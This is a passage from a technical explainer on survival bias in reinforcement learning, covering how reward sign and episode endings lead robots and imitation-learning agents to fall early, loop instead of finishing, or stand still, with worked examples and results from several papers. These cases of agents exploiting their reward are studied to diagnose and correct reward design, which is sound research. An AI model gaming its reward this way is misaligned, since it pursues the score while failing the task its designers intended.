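The method works only if the untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance. As a rule of thumb, Vasan and colleagues suggest at least 10 successes in 20,000 steps of random movement. At that rate, with their settings, about one in eight training batches contains a step that reaches the goal. The designer can get more successes by adjusting the time limit. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the target, but it can also leave the robot stuck somewhere uninformative. For one robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 successes, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8.

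They then trained two robot arms and two wheeled robots from camera images, using a reward of −1 per step and no other reward. All four learned their tasks in 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller gain than in simulation.

### Robots that fall early and robots that stand still

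A walking robot's episode typically ends when it falls, so a negative reward per step encourages it to fall sooner. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the ANYmal robot using a reward with nine terms. Two are positive and measure how well the robot follows commands for its speed and rate of turning. Six penalise things like bouncing, jerky movements and collisions, and the last rewards long steps and penalises short ones. The episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground.

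The speed term is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds in metres per second. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk at 1 m/s receives only 0.018 out of a possible 1. An untrained robot also moves jerkily, so its penalties can easily exceed its rewards. Suppose its total is −0.5 per step and γ is 0.99. Falling after 10 steps gives a return of −4.8, while staying up indefinitely gives −50. A good walker would have a positive total, but the robot has not yet learned to walk, and falling quickly gives a higher return than anything else it has learned to do.

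Handling time limits correctly doesn't remove this incentive. Rudin and colleagues bootstrap at time-outs, meaning that their algorithm adds the estimated value of continuing. This raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%. But the estimate is negative for a clumsy robot, while the algorithm adds zero after a fall.

The training code released with the paper, legged_gym, replaces any negative total reward for a step with zero, a safeguard the paper doesn't mention. In LeggedGym-Ex, a library derived from that code, the setting is called "only_positive_rewards" and is on by default, according to the library's *legged robot config* documentation. With this clipping, no step can be worse than the zero reward after a fall, so the robot never gains by falling.

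Clipping the total at zero means that any further penalties have no effect. A robot with a total of −0.1 and one with −3 receive the same reward, so the algorithm gets no signal that the first moves better. Clipping can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose one gait has totals of 1 and −3 on alternate steps, and a smoother gait has 0.2 on every step. Over two steps, the first gait adds up to −2 and the second to 0.4. After clipping, the first adds up to 1, so it earns more reward than the smoother gait. How much this matters depends on the weights, since clipping has no effect on a robot whose total stays positive.

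Other designs make falling unattractive without clipping. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival reward of 1 by an energy factor between 0 and 1. Wasteful movement lowers the reward but cannot make it negative, and the reward still differs between gaits. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) penalises each step until the robot is close to its target and adds a fixed penalty for falling. Like any failure penalty, it has to outweigh the step penalties that the robot would avoid by falling. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) removes falling from the reward. The algorithm checks at the end of each episode whether the robot has fallen and constrains the policy's probability of falling to zero, so the designer doesn't have to weigh a fall against other reward terms.

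If falling loses reward, a robot can learn to stand still. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on its hardest terrain, such as balance beams and stepping stones, a robot that starts training with no prior skills often stops short of the obstacle rather than risk a fall. With only an exponential reward for following speed commands, it never overcomes this problem. Under Rudin and colleagues' formula, a stationary robot commanded to move at 0.5 m/s still receives 0.37 per step, which adds up to 37 at γ = 0.99. Crossing successfully is worth 100, and falling at once is worth nothing. Standing still is therefore the better choice for any robot that falls on more than 63% of its attempts, as a beginner on a balance beam probably would. A common remedy is to reward the robot for approaching a goal position, but this requires the robot to track its own position (odometry), which the one in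 *Light-Loco-Parkour* cannot do.

Rewards for reaching a position can lead a robot to delay moving. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its main reward at the end of the episode and penalties throughout, which are larger while it walks. Discounting gives later penalties less weight, so the robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. *Agile But Safe* (2024) includes a penalty for standing still away from the goal while facing the wrong way.

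### Rewards from human trainers

A person can also supply the reward directly, by watching an agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined records from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car, and found that 45 of them gave more positive than negative reward in total. The other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly positive reward.

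In a task that ends at a goal, a trainer's generous rewards can teach the agent to avoid the goal. If a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn a discounted return of about 50 by repeating it forever. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A few approving key presses along the way are enough to make a loop rewarding, so the trainer may create one unintentionally.

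To test the idea, they took models of the rewards that 19 people gave in the mountain-car task and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 failed in the same way. With all 19 models, agents collected more human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where agents consider only the immediate reward. However, the original trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0 and might have given different rewards to agents that looked further ahead.

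A second experiment removed this weakness. Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid, and each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total reward. Even half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward created such a loop. Some trainers noticed that praise was not working, and one reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

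Setting γ to 0 avoids the problem, but the trainer then has to approve or correct each move, because the agent ignores where its moves lead. Making every reward negative would also work if the goal were the only exit, but the designer would have to know this in advance. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead moved the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let the task continue, so that it no longer gave up future rewards by finishing. They point out that this is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a reward whose return matches what the agent expects from a new start.

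With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned about as well as those with lower discount factors. They also learned more than a fixed route: of the 19 that had trained successfully, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test positions off the best path. When the experimenters blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with only two agents across all other discount factors.

Knox and Stone then added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. If falling into the pit ends the episode and the trainer gives only negative reward, the agent's best policy is to fall in as soon as possible, because that stops the negative reward, as falling does for a clumsy walking robot. Returning the agent to the start after it reached the goal or fell into the pit again produced clearly better results than ending the episode.

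These results depended on a planner that updated its value estimates for the whole grid about 40 times per step, which is impractical in large tasks. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on states near the agent, the average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272, even though the task continued after the goal. All value estimates started at zero, so positive rewards made familiar places look better than unexplored ones. In the version with the pit, where episodes ended at either exit, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspect that it was less able to find the rewarding loops that kept the stronger planner away from the goal.

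## Which way do rewards learned from demonstrations lean?

Knox and Stone's human trainers tended to give more positive than negative rewards. In adversarial imitation, no person gives rewards, and the bias comes from the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward.

### Three formulas for one discriminator

With D again standing for the probability that a state-action pair is the expert's, three formulas for the reward are common:

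- The positive reward, −log(1 − D), is above zero for every D.
- The negative reward, log D, is below zero for every D.
- The two-signed reward, log D − log(1 − D), is above zero when D is more than 1/2 and below zero when D is less.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for whichever of two pairs looks more like the expert's. But they differ in whether they favor longer or shorter episodes. Suppose an untrained agent gets D = 0.1 on every step and γ is 0.99. Lasting 100 steps instead of 10 raises its return from 1.0 to 6.7 under the positive reward, but lowers it from −22 to −146 under the negative reward and from −21 to −139 under the two-signed reward.

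Ho and Ermon's original method uses the positive reward, which remains the usual choice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give it as the method's reward in their survey, and the imitation library, a collection of imitation learning algorithms, also computes it. They note that this reward grows sharply as D approaches 1 and describe a fix that clips it at a maximum. Clipping lowers the largest rewards but leaves all of them positive. The two-signed reward comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later variant that also tries to recover a reusable reward.

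Papers define D differently, so anyone copying these formulas has to check which definition applies. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair is the agent's. Their agent minimises a cost of log D, so its reward is −log D, the positive reward in their notation. A programmer who uses log D as the reward, but defines D as the probability that a pair is the expert's, gets the negative reward instead. Kostrikov and colleagues mix the two definitions in one paper. Their training objective pushes D up on the agent's pairs, but their reward formulas make sense only if D is high on the expert's. Taken literally, this would reward the agent for looking unlike the expert.

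### A loop that earns more than the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive reward's survival bias with a task that has three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal. The agent moves from s₁ to s₂. From s₂, it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s₁. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. Another agent that goes back once visits s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂ and then the goal.

An ideal discriminator compares how large a share of each party's steps a pair makes up. Its output is the expert's share divided by the sum of the two shares. Two of the rival's four steps lead from s₁ to s₂, one leads back and one leads to the goal, which gives these values:

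| Step | Expert's share | Rival's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of

0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

and the rival's path has a return of

0.69 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator is certain that the backward step is not the expert's, and the formula gives that step the lowest reward it can. But the lowest reward is zero, and the step lets the agent collect another 0.69 before it finishes. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two rewards because it uses base-10 logarithms. This divides every reward by the same number and does not affect the comparison.)

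The expert's path has the higher return only if the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.02, but the ratio of the two rewards is 0.63, so the condition fails. With these rewards, it would hold only if γ were below about 0.73.

The other two formulas make the loop unattractive here. They give an infinitely negative reward at D = 0, and even if the discriminator's output never fell below 0.01, the reward for the backward step would be about −4.6.

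In the three-state task the discriminator still finds the rival's steps partly convincing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that a perfect judge of actions would not help. Their ideal discriminator gives a reward of R whenever the agent takes the action that the expert would take in that state, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the agent has copied the expert up to the last step before the goal. Finishing brings R. The agent can instead take a wrong step for 0, return with an expert step for R, and repeat this forever. Discounted to the moment of the decision, the loop brings

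γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R if γ > 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above about 0.618. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of R or the length of the expert's path. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 50R. Looping once and then finishing yields γR + γ²R, which exceeds R above the same threshold, so even a single loop is enough for the agent to gain.

The argument assumes that an expert action can undo each wrong one. A real detour may take longer, but at γ = 0.99 the loop would still earn a higher return than the expert's path, even with 68 wrong steps for every expert step.

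Jena and colleagues found this behaviour in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. In the simplest task, the agent only had to cross an empty room to a goal. With the positive reward, trained agents reached it in 3% of test episodes. In the other four tasks, they never succeeded and every episode ran to the time limit.

Kostrikov and colleagues report a similar failure with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. People wearing virtual-reality headsets demonstrated how to reach a given block or push one block next to another. The arm had to finish in as few steps as possible. With 600 demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn what the people had shown.

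Some behaviour that looks like survival bias has another cause. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues trained an agent on ten human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. In the standard game, where a crash ends the episode, Ho and Ermon's method scored 258, slightly above the human's 254. When they removed early endings, so that every episode ran to the time limit, the score fell to 170. From some starting positions the craft hovered over the landing site instead of touching down, even though hovering could not prolong the episode.

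They attribute the hovering to survival bias, but the sign of the reward alone cannot explain it, because all episodes had the same length. They also found that, on the ground, the learned reward for leaving the engines off was only slightly higher than for other actions, which suggests that the agent hovered because it had little incentive to settle.

### Can a reward with both signs avoid the problem?

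Jena and colleagues recommend the two-signed reward, which they call neutral. Their ideal discriminator now gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that is one step from the goal still gets R for finishing. If it loops, it gets

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

which is negative for every γ. Looping therefore never pays. Ending the episode early by some other route doesn't pay either, because the agent's last action is then one that the expert would not have taken. That action brings −R, whereas continuing along the expert's path brings R and possibly more.

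This comparison shows which policy is best for an agent that can already follow the expert, which an untrained agent cannot do. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is low on most of the agent's steps and the two-signed reward is mostly negative. The agent then often learns to end episodes early rather than imitate, much as a clumsy walking robot learns to fall.

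The argument has a further difficulty, which does not go away after the early phase. It assumes that the agent can collect R on step after step, but the discriminator keeps training. The more often the agent takes an expert action, the closer D comes to 1/2 for that action, and at D = 1/2 the two-signed reward is zero. With an ideal discriminator, the reward for a pair equals

log(expert's share / agent's share)

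When the reward is the log of the expert's probability divided by the agent's, its average over the agent's own steps is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's distribution is from the expert's. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the average reward is negative until the agent matches the expert. For example, if the expert uses two actions equally often and the agent uses them 80% and 20% of the time, the agent gets log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for the first action and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the second, an average of −0.19 per step.

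By similar reasoning, with an ideal discriminator, the positive reward averages between 0 and 0.69 per step, and the negative reward averages −0.69 or less. The two-signed reward therefore favours short episodes while the agent is imperfect, but less strongly than the negative reward does.

Measurements by Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, are consistent with this. They recorded the logarithm of the ratio, which is the two-signed reward, while agents learned a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders. A large fraction of the values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching to about −2. These agents were trained on other, non-negative rewards, but an agent trained on the two-signed reward would presumably receive similar or lower values.

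Chirra and colleagues found that agents trained on either the two-signed reward or the negative reward performed poorly on simplified arcade games. They think the agents learned to end their games early because the rewards were mostly negative. On simulated robots, where they fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, the two-signed reward did slightly better than the positive one.

The contrast is even clearer in the results of Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*. Agents learned six control tasks from five expert episodes each, using proximal policy optimization. The scores below are normalised, with about 1 for a good imitation:

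| Task | Does a fall end the episode? | Positive | Negative | Two-signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The choice of reward formula makes almost no difference in tasks where the agent cannot shorten the episode. In tasks where the agent can fall, the negative reward fails every time, and the reward that can be positive or negative fails nearly as often. These tasks cannot support Wang's conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers imagine, because four of them mostly require staying upright and the other two have episodes of fixed length.

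A reward can also be too positive. Wang tried e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.72, so even the least convincing step receives 1. It scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. The plain reward D, which lies between 0 and 1, succeeded on all three. Wang suspects that the guaranteed minimum reward harms early learning. An agent that receives at least 1 for any step has relatively little to gain from making its steps more expert-like.

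The two-signed reward can work despite its bias, depending on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, this reward worked very well with TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, but poorly with proximal policy optimization. The negative reward failed with both.

These results seem to contradict those of Jena and colleagues, whose agents did best with the two-signed reward. The tasks explain most of the difference. In two of the five grid worlds the goal is the only exit, so a pull towards ending the episode is a pull towards the goal. Both the negative and the two-signed reward succeeded there in every test episode. The other three tasks have wrong exits as well:

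- In a room with four doors, opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts.
- In a room with a red and a blue door, the agent must open the red one first, but opening the blue one always ends the episode.
- In a room with lava, touching the lava ends the episode.

The two-signed reward succeeded in 97%, 91% and 97% of test episodes, compared with 93%, 83% and 85% for the negative reward. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes across three training runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. In the room with four doors, the agents with the negative reward also had shorter episodes on average, which is consistent with taking the nearest exit.

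The two-signed reward has the same bias in the grid world and in Hopper, but the bias does far more damage in Hopper. A grid-world agent must find an exit to end the episode, and the expert needs only about ten steps to complete the task. In Hopper, almost any mistake can end the episode, and the expert keeps going for up to 1,000 steps.

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula by having a language model propose and recombine reward functions. After 200 candidates, they kept one that lies between 0 and 1. Its value is 0.25 for a pair that the expert visits as often as the agent. For a pair with a log ratio of −2, typical of nearly random behaviour, its value is about 0.002, compared with 0.13 for the usual positive reward. An incompetent agent therefore gains almost no reward by surviving. The new formula outperformed the positive reward on the arcade games. But it is never negative,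 so a competent agent still loses reward by finishing, and this would not show up in either the games or the fixed-length robot tasks.

### What occupancy matching leaves out

Ho and Ermon proved that their method brings the agent's occupancy measure towards the expert's. This proof doesn't rule out the loop in the three-state task, even though a looping agent's occupancy measure differs from the expert's. The proof applies to tasks that never end, where every policy's occupancy measure has the same total weight. If a program ignores everything after the last step, the weights of a T-step episode add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so the agent can change the total by changing T.

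Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) state in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that each of the common reward formulas corresponds to minimising some divergence between the expert and the agent, provided that all episodes have the same length. An episodic task also meets this condition if the absorbing state counts as part of every episode, because every episode is then infinitely long.

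The discriminator can't detect a change in episode length, because it trains on batches of pairs, which show how common each pair is relative to the others but not how many steps an episode had. Without discounting, however, the agent's return equals the average reward per step multiplied by the number of steps. The theory covers only the average, so the agent can still change its return by making episodes longer or shorter.

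Suppose an expert drives three laps of a track, at 100 steps per lap, and then parks, which ends the episode. An agent drives thirty laps and then parks. Both visit the same places in almost the same proportions, so D is about 1/2 everywhere on the track. Parking is one of the expert's 301 steps but only one of the agent's 3,001, which gives D = 0.91 and a positive reward of 2.4. Each step of driving gives a reward of 0.69, so four more steps give more reward than parking. At γ = 0.99, driving forever gives a discounted total of about 69.

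If the absorbing state were included and the agent matched the expert, D would also be 1/2 in that state. The agent would then get 0.69 per step after parking, the same as while driving, so the length of the episode would no longer matter. Kostrikov and colleagues base their remedy on this idea.

Orsini and colleagues measured how much of the positive reward's success depends on its survival bias. In five of their ten tasks, episodes end early if a robot falls or a robotic hand drops a pen. The positive reward did much better on these tasks than the other formulas when the program ignored the absorbing state, but the advantage disappeared when the program included that state. They conclude that, without the absorbing state, much of the learning comes from the bias rather than from imitation.

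Keeping every episode the same length also restores the theory's assumption. By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user tries to train Ho and Ermon's method or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

### Does the bias vanish at equilibrium?

A bias can remain even after the discriminator and the agent have adapted to each other. Suppose the agent has learned to behave exactly like the expert, so that D is 1/2 on every pair the expert visits. As Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues note, the positive reward then only indicates whether a pair belongs to the expert's behaviour. The reward is 0.69 if it does and, ideally, 0 if it doesn't. These are the rewards of Jena and colleagues' ideal discriminator, with R = 0.69. If the agent can loop and γ is above 0.618, it gains by leaving the expert's path, so perfect imitation is not an equilibrium.

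The discriminator does make finishing more rewarding as the agent loops more. In the three-state task, suppose the agent visits s₁ an average of n times per episode. As n grows, the step to the goal makes up a smaller share of the agent's steps, and an ideal discriminator gives that step D = n/(n + 1). The positive reward for finishing is therefore log(n + 1). Looping forever from s₂ is worth 0.69γ/(1 − γ²), and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour when these two values are equal.

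At γ = 0.9, looping is worth 3.3, and the balance lies at about 26 visits to s₁ per episode, compared with the expert's one. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth 34.5, and the balance lies at about 10¹⁵ visits. For numerical stability, programs usually cap the reward by keeping 1 − D at or above some small number. If that number is 10⁻⁸, no reward can exceed 18.4, so at γ = 0.99 the agent never has a reason to finish.

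The negative reward has the opposite problem. A Hopper that perfectly copies 1,000 steps of expert hopping gets −0.69 per step, a return of −69 at γ = 0.99. If one bad action could end the episode immediately, the agent would get a higher return by taking it, unless the discriminator gave that action a D below about 10⁻³⁰. A limited number of demonstrations can't justify a value that low. In a grid world with a ten-step expert, the return is only −6.6, so a D below about 0.001 is enough to deter the agent. This may be why the negative reward did fairly well in the rooms with wrong exits.

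The two-signed reward is the only one of the three under which perfect imitation is stable. It is 0 on the expert's pairs and negative elsewhere, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the expert's path. It also discourages the driver from doing thirty laps, because each step on the track then has a reward slightly below 0, while parking has a reward of 2.3. But the agent has to go through a long period of mostly negative rewards before it imitates the expert perfectly.

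Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues consider the reward unlikely to converge in real training when the expert's data are limited. In their version of Lunar Lander, where episodes don't end early, every adversarial method they tested alternated between hovering and landing as training continued.

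## Can an agent do well knowing only when episodes end?

In a task where a fall ends the episode, an imitating agent may do well partly because of the demonstrations and partly because of the sign of its reward. Experimenters can separate the two effects by training another agent with the same algorithm but with a constant reward and no demonstrations. This agent can learn about the task only from when its episodes end.

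### Hopper without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair, which makes the positive reward 0.69 on every step. The agents scored about 1,000 on the task's own reward, which was roughly a third of the expert's score but higher than that of behavioural cloning, which was trained on the expert's demonstrations.

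A Hopper can earn about the same score by standing still, because its alive bonus of 1 per step adds up to 1,000 over a full episode. MushroomRL's default settings subtract 0.001 times the sum of the squared motor commands at each step. The robot has three motors, each taking commands between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.003 per step, or 3 per episode. A robot that stays upright without moving forward therefore scores between 997 and 1,000.

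The agents probably stood still, judging by their score. A Hopper that moved forward at a speed of 1 for 500 steps and then fell would also score about 1,000, half of it for moving forward. But a constant reward gives an agent no reason to move forward and a strong reason not to fall, so standing still is more likely.

An expert that stays up for the whole episode also gets 1,000 points from the bonus, so about 2,000 of its points come from hopping. If the agents stood still, they earned the bonus and almost nothing else. A score close to the expert's is therefore still good evidence of imitation on Hopper, but a score of 1,000 is not.

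The comparison with behavioural cloning is less striking because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every 20th step of each demonstration, as Ho and Ermon had done, to make imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with Ho and Ermon's method when given the full demonstrations. But their broader point doesn't depend on cloning. If an algorithm can often solve a task with any strictly positive reward, its success is weak evidence that it learned a good reward.

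### Five grid worlds with a constant reward

Jena and colleagues also tested constant positive and constant negative rewards in their five grid worlds from the Gym Minigrid package. In Empty, the agent starts at a random position in an empty room and has to reach a goal. In DoorKey, it first has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The three rooms with wrong exits are GoToDoor (four doors), RedBlueDoors (a red and a blue door) and DistShift (lava).

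The positions and colours of objects change between episodes, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Jena and colleagues also disabled the "Done" action, so that episodes could end only through events in the grid.

The table compares rewards from a trained discriminator with constant rewards, obtained by fixing D at 0.5. Each figure is the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

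| Task | Constant, +0.69 | Trained, −log(1 − D) | Constant, −0.69 | Trained, log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 0% | 38% | 93% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| DistShift | 0% | 0% | 65% | 85% |

Adding 1,000 demonstrations made almost no difference with the positive reward, while their contribution with the negative reward varied by task. In Empty, the agent trained with the negative reward succeeded every time without demonstrations because reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation.

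In DoorKey too, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal, so the correct policy is again optimal under a constant negative reward. But until the agent happens to pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to the goal, all its episodes run to the time limit and have the same return. A trained discriminator gives higher rewards for expert-like steps along the way, which probably explains the rise from 25% to 100%.

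RedBlueDoors is the clearest case of demonstrations overcoming the bias. The quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which is always a failure. The agent with the constant reward never completed the task, while an agent with a trained discriminator succeeded 83% of the time.

For GoToDoor, the paper gives two figures for the constant negative reward, 25% in the text and 38% in its results table. Jena and colleagues explain the 25% by noting that an agent that opens the nearest door would find the red one a quarter of the time. The 38% comes from 60 test episodes, which would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the true rate were 25%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the episodes come from only three trained agents. A constant reward contains no information about colour, so the 38% is unlikely to reflect a learned preference for red.

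The 65% in DistShift is harder to interpret, because touching the lava would also have stopped the penalties. The small number of training runs may explain the figure. If two agents had learned to reach the goal and one had learned to touch the lava, the success rate would have been 67%.

### One method with opposite biases

Hopper favours agents that prolong their episodes and Empty favours agents that end them, so an algorithm with a strong bias can look very good on one and very bad on the other. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to test for this, called EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−.

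Both tasks have the same three states, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent always moves from the first state to the second. There it can return to the first state or move to the third, which ends the episode. If it never does, the episode stops after 10 steps. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert keeps moving between the first two states in EarlyTerm+ and ends the episode after two steps in EarlyTerm−.

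An agent that chooses at random lasts 3.9 steps on average. Freire and colleagues scale scores so that this agent gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Counting one reward per step, an agent that never leaves gets a total of −10 in EarlyTerm−, compared with −3.9 for the random agent and −2 for the expert. Its scaled score is

(−10 + 3.9) / (−2 + 3.9) ≈ −3.3

An agent that always ends the episode immediately gets about −0.3 in EarlyTerm+. A biased algorithm can therefore do worse than chance on one task and perfectly on the other.

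Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of Ho and Ermon's method on both tasks, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps each. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, another collection of algorithms, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from Justin Fu's code release, did the opposite. A shortage of data cannot explain the failures, since the tasks have only three states and each algorithm received as many expert steps as training steps.

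A researcher who compared these implementations only on Hopper might conclude that the first two imitate better, while one who used only Empty might conclude that the third does. Neither would find out much about how well the algorithms learn from an expert, so the two EarlyTerm tasks are useful mainly as a pair.

The suite also included an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between segments of behaviour. On the EarlyTerm tasks, some of its runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. The implementation compared segments of equal length and ignored episode endings. Since every step in a task has the same reward, every segment had the same total, and the comparisons contained no information. Each run kept its network's initial reward, so chance determined whether the agent favoured long or short episodes. This is an extreme case of the ambiguity that Knox and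 colleagues described, in which a constant added to every reward cannot be identified from comparisons.

### How much an ending rule reveals

According to the documentation of the imitation library, a learner can solve CartPole and MountainCar by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. In CartPole, a constant reward of +1, or any other positive number, at every step is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that balances the pole. In MountainCar the sign is negative, and the agent still has to find the flag by exploring, but it needs no further information about the task.

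The ending rule contains information that the designer put there, such as the angle at which a pole counts as fallen. This is a separate problem from an algorithm's bias, which determines whether the algorithm uses that information correctly before it has seen any demonstrations. An algorithm with the right bias may need no expert, but the wrong bias makes it avoid the flag in MountainCar.

An algorithm without any bias can still exploit the rule that ends episodes. Suppose the expert balances the pole for all 500 steps in the demonstrations, while the agent's early episodes end after 20. The absorbing state is then common in the agent's experience and absent from the expert's. An algorithm that learns a reward for that state can soon learn to penalize it, which leaves the agent with the standard CartPole task of keeping the pole up. The algorithm needs the demonstrations only to learn that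 ending the episode is bad, and doesn't have to learn how the expert moves the cart. The documentation for the imitation library therefore says that correcting the bias only gives all algorithms an equal chance to exploit the leak.

An agent can learn more from the ending rule and the sign of the reward in some tasks than in others. In CartPole, the two define the whole task. In Hopper, they seem to account for about a third of the expert's score, and in RedBlueDoors, they lead the agent to the wrong door.

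The same leak affects research without demonstrations. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play games by rewarding them only for reaching situations they had predicted badly, not for the game's score. The researchers warn that an artificial reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the player has to keep a ball in play to knock out bricks, so a long game usually means a high score.

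Burda and colleagues therefore hid the endings from the learning algorithm. When the agent died, the algorithm treated death like any other move and added the estimated value of the next game's start. Their reward was a squared prediction error, which is never negative, so setting the value after death to zero would have created a survival bias.

The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, which brought little reward because they had seen it so often that they could predict it well. With one method for representing the screen, they collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. The games thus remained learnable without the signal, although an agent could still learn from where it found itself after an ending.

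### Making every episode the same length

The documentation for the imitation library recommends testing imitation and reward learning only on fixed-horizon tasks. In these tasks, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so knowing its sign is useless. Some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, already have a fixed horizon, and experimenters can convert most others.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues provided an early example in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where they trained agents from people's choices between short video clips. They wanted human feedback to be the agents' only guidance, so they removed all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ended an episode after a fall with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent had to learn about this penalty from people's choices.

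In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also blacked out the score on the screen. Information about dying had to come from the people comparing clips, who were told that any clip showing a death was "definitely bad". When a program made the comparisons instead, it applied a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong.

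Other researchers can now use ready-made conversions. Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *seals User Guide*, present a toolkit whose "renovated environments" remove indirect sources of information about the reward, including episode boundaries and visible scores. One of its conversion tools, documented in seals' *Miscellaneous utilities*, sits between the agent and the original task and works as follows:

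1. While the original task is running, the tool passes on its observations and rewards unchanged.
2. When the task ends, the tool passes on the final observation and reward but reports that the episode is still going.
3. On every later step, it ignores the agent's action, repeats the final observation and returns a fixed reward, which is 0 by default.

The episode then continues until a separate time limit stops it. Suppose an expert reaches MountainCar's flag after 110 steps and the limit is 200. The converted demonstration contains another 90 steps at the flag, or 45% of the total. An agent that loops in the valley has no such steps, so a discriminator can now detect that it never finished. The experimenter has to convert both the demonstrations and the agent's episodes, because otherwise the discriminator could identify the agent's episodes by their padding alone.

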